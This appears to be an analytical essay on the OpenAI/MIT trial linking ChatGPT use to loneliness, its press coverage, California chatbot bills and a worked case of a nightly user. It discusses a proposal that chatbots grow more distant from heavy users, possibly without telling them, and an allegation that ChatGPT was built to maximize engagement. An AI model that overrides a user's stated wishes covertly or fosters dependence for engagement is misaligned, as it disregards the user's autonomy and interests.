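In the March version of the trial paper, Fang and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone spends more time with it, and encourage them to see other people. This would be paternalistic toward a user who came for warmth and never asked for less of it.

The trial gave the idea little support, even in March. In the March results, people with long daily use did worse with the neutral voice, the most distant chatbot in the trial, than with text, but they did not do worse with the engaging voice. If those results had held up, they would have been a reason not to be distant with heavy users. The team withdrew them in October, so the trial provides no evidence either way. It also didn't test a chatbot that gradually becomes more distant, because the neutral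 voice was formal from the first day.

The researchers were cautious about the link between time spent with ChatGPT and loneliness. The joint announcement from OpenAI and the Media Lab warned against generalizing the results. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang cautioned against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people, noting that the study had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no comparison group that went without one. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Jason Phang of OpenAI also described the results to the journalist Casey Newton as "correlations from a preliminary study".

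Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT authors, told Newton the takeaway was that a chatbot's effects depend on its design: "Not all chatbots are made equal." ChatGPT may well affect users differently from an app that sells romance, but the trial compared only versions of ChatGPT, and the October revision reports no significant differences between them.

### How the press reported the studies

Much of the coverage left out these cautions. Fortune (2025) told readers that "ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier", then made the weaker claim that frequent use "may be linked" to loneliness. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists headlines including Vice's "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It" and Gizmodo's "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds". Gizmodo's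 headline is hard to reconcile with the trial, whose participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end than at the start.

That small average fall led to the opposite headline elsewhere. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". Without a comparison group, the reassuring headline is no better supported than the alarming ones. Some reports were more careful, such as Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, which said it was still unclear how much chatbots make people feel lonelier and how much they worsen loneliness in people already prone to it.

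This coverage followed the March version. Newton and AI Frontiers both repeated its claim that voice conversations reduced loneliness, which the team later withdrew.

### The case for protection

Supporters of limits argue that assistants should step in because heavy users fare worse, people may not notice that they are becoming dependent, and companies profit from keeping them engaged. Newton argues much of this in his column. He asks companies to look for early signs of unhealthy use and to nudge people who spend several hours a day in their apps. He also wants lawmakers to warn companies against getting lonely users hooked and then raising the price.

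Newton's column interprets the same result on heavy use and loneliness in two ways. He first says that the studies do not suggest that heavy use directly causes loneliness, and that lonely people are more likely to seek bonds with chatbots. He later says the research suggests a danger that compelling chatbots "will pull people away from human connections", and only this second reading supports limits.

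The best evidence for the second reading came later, from other teams. In the French experiment by Fréget and colleagues, people asked to confide in an AI every day became lonelier. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness. This part of the argument is therefore stronger than it was in March 2025, though the OpenAI and MIT trial did little to strengthen it.

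The claim that people don't notice dependence forming is harder to check. According to AI Frontiers, the heaviest tenth of users in the study were almost three times as likely as the lightest tenth to feel distress if ChatGPT was unavailable. But participants reported this distress themselves, so they had evidently noticed it. Someone who was dependent without knowing it would probably score low on the same questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with a chatbot can change how a person judges that relationship, which is a reason to expect such people to exist, but neither study tested this.

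The profit motive is easier to document, at least for companion apps. Newton notes that Replika and Nomi charge monthly subscriptions, whose benefits include longer chatbot memory, and sell extras such as AI "selfies" through in-app currencies. Madeline Reinecke, who studies human-AI relationships at Oxford, told AI Frontiers that tailoring responses to users' beliefs and expectations could make people dependent.

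Florida makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in June 2026. Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* that the state argues OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximize engagement and subscription revenue. Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others* quotes a passage on addiction from the suit that relies on a clinician from the Addiction Center, not on either of the March studies.

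OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". In a later article on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

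But the 2025 post also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who comes back every evening because they can't face calling a friend would count as a success on that measure. Still, a company's motive to keep people talking doesn't show that talking harms them. That motive is also an odd reason to let the same companies decide how much conversation is good for a person. If the worry is profit, outside rules or limits that users control seem a more natural response.

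### The case for deference

The case for leaving the choice to users is more scattered. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states the general principle, which is to maximize users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". The findings most useful to this side are that emotional use is rare and that the engaging voice did no measurable harm. The joint announcement stressed both, though it did not use them to argue against limits. This side can also point out that nobody has shown that the amount of use people choose is bad for them, and that lonely adults may value the contact. Together, these points can make limits on everyone look unjustified.

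Rarity is a good reason not to impose a limit on everyone, because it would interrupt most people unnecessarily, but it doesn't justify doing nothing for the few who need help. According to the announcement, effects on such a small group "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends".

Those who say harm is unproven are right about the trial. The French experiment is the strongest reply to them, though a defender of users' choice can reasonably object that its participants confided in an AI because the researchers asked them to. That objection does not settle how much proof a company or lawmaker should need before acting. A reminder that users can dismiss with one tap surely needs less proof than a cap that nobody can lift.

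The trial was too small to rule out a modest harm from the engaging voice. If that voice keeps people talking longer, and longer use is harmful, then comparing people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time would hide part of the harm.

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, interviewed users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down in 2023, and their responses show most clearly how much people value these conversations. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that dozens of users contacted her and that many expressed deep grief. They knew that the chatbot was not a person. Many had been through loss or isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic, and had found the chatbot a more satisfying friend than the people they had met.

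Guingrich, whose own trial found no significant harm from a companion chatbot, asks in the same article what alternatives heavy users have and "how accessible are those alternatives". A limit on use does little harm to someone who can call a sister instead, but it may leave others with nobody to talk to that evening.

People can value something without benefiting from it. The French participants found their conversations pleasant and became lonelier anyway. But the strongest form of deference to users' choices doesn't depend on the contact being beneficial, because adults are generally free to spend their time in ways that aren't good for them.

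The evidence matters more to supporters of limits than to defenders of users' choice. Little would be left of the case for limits if heavy use proved harmless, but a defender of choice could accept that it was harmful and still say that the choice belongs to the user. Evidence that the chatbot had created the user's wish for its company would trouble that defender more, and Kirk and colleagues worry about this possibility.

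### What lawmakers took from the trial

In 2025, California's legislature considered SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. A staff analysis for a July hearing, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), describes "a separate survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users" and says that only a few of them used ChatGPT as a companion, and that those few were lonelier and socialized less. The analysis does not name the trial, but its footnote leads to the Scientific American article, which describes the Media Lab and OpenAI's randomized trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users.

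The analysis of the bill describes an experiment as a survey, and heavy users as people who used ChatGPT for companionship. The second mistake matters more, because it makes the trial sound like evidence about companion chatbots, the subject of the bill. That mistake is understandable, because Scientific American reports in a single sentence that only a small group of participants had emotional or personal conversations and that heavy use was associated with more loneliness. The first half of that sentence fits the platform analysis better than the trial, in which the researchers assigned about a third of participants to personal conversations.

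In its coverage of the bill, StateScoop credits the March study with revealing that companion chatbots can be more addictive than social media, but the trial included neither companion apps nor social media.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill along with the California Chamber of Commerce and others. They objected that it would cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which they said don't carry the same risks as a chatbot that plays a realistic character. They also argued that repeated reminders and outside audits would be a burden with little benefit to users. The committee's staff replied that people do become attached to general-purpose chatbots, and cited a newspaper profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. The trade groups could have made a stronger case by citing the platform analysis, which found emotional use to be rare, and the staff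 could have done so by pointing out that the trial they had just described tested ChatGPT itself.

The July version of the bill would have required chatbots to remind users of any age every three hours that they were not talking to a human, and required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use. According to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the law that passed requires reminders to take a break every three hours only for users the company knows to be minors, and the committee's list of the law's requirements no longer includes the rule about encouraging use. A further bill, SB 1119, would limit children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting.

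The March studies provide little basis for any of these numbers. Both excluded people under 18, and the heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. There may be good reasons to protect children from long sessions with a chatbot, but the evidence for them has to come from other research.

### An adult who talks to a chatbot every evening

Suppose a man talks to ChatGPT for 25 minutes every evening and has asked it not to suggest seeing friends. His daily use would be almost five times the trial's average and near the top of its range.

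If ChatGPT does as he asks, it respects a clear wish about his own life. No finding shows whether his evenings are making him lonelier or helping him, though the French experiment is the closest evidence that they might do harm. It is also unclear whether the suggestions he has switched off would do him any good. Fang and colleagues noted in March that the text version of ChatGPT already often suggested social activities, but the October revision reports no significant advantage for people who typed. The trial did not randomly assign the suggestions, so this is only a hint that they may not help.

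OpenAI's own policies lend support to both sides. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and stated explicitly in the Model Spec that its models should support users' real-world relationships. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, and ChatGPT should respond to these signs by encouraging contact with other people. This resembles half of what Fang and colleagues proposed in March, but the trigger is signs of attachment rather than time spent. Whether it applies to this man depends on why he made his request. He may have a full social life and be tired of the advice, or he may be avoiding everyone he knows.

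A reminder to take a break would interfere less. OpenAI introduced such reminders for long sessions in August 2025, in a post that does not mention the studies. Its sample message has a button labeled "Keep chatting". Neither March study tested reminders. A 25-minute session may not count as long, since it is far below California's three hours and the several hours a day Newton had in mind. A break would not address the man's situation anyway, because he already stops after 25 minutes and the question is what he does with the rest of his week.

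He could also set a limit in advance, for example by deciding on Sunday to talk to ChatGPT on no more than four evenings that week. This respects his choice and helps if he tends to regret the habit later. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because the researchers paid people to stop completely, and most had used AI for practical tasks. However, the man's request not to hear about friends is also a limit set in advance, and honoring only the advance choices that reduce his use would be inconsistent.

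Growing distance, the design that Fang and colleagues suggested, has the weakest support. No finding in the October revision supports it, and the withdrawn March results for the neutral voice were evidence against it. It could also hurt him. Some Replika users in the Scientific American article became distressed when their chatbot did not give the support they expected, and a man who relies on these conversations might take a more distant tone as another rejection. He would also have no chance to object if ChatGPT became more distant without telling him.

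On present evidence, the most defensible course is probably for ChatGPT to respect the request, ask him once whether he wants to set a limit, and accept his answer. That would change if he said he was losing touch with people and was unhappy about it, because ChatGPT would then be responding to what he said about his own life rather than to an average drawn from other people's lives.
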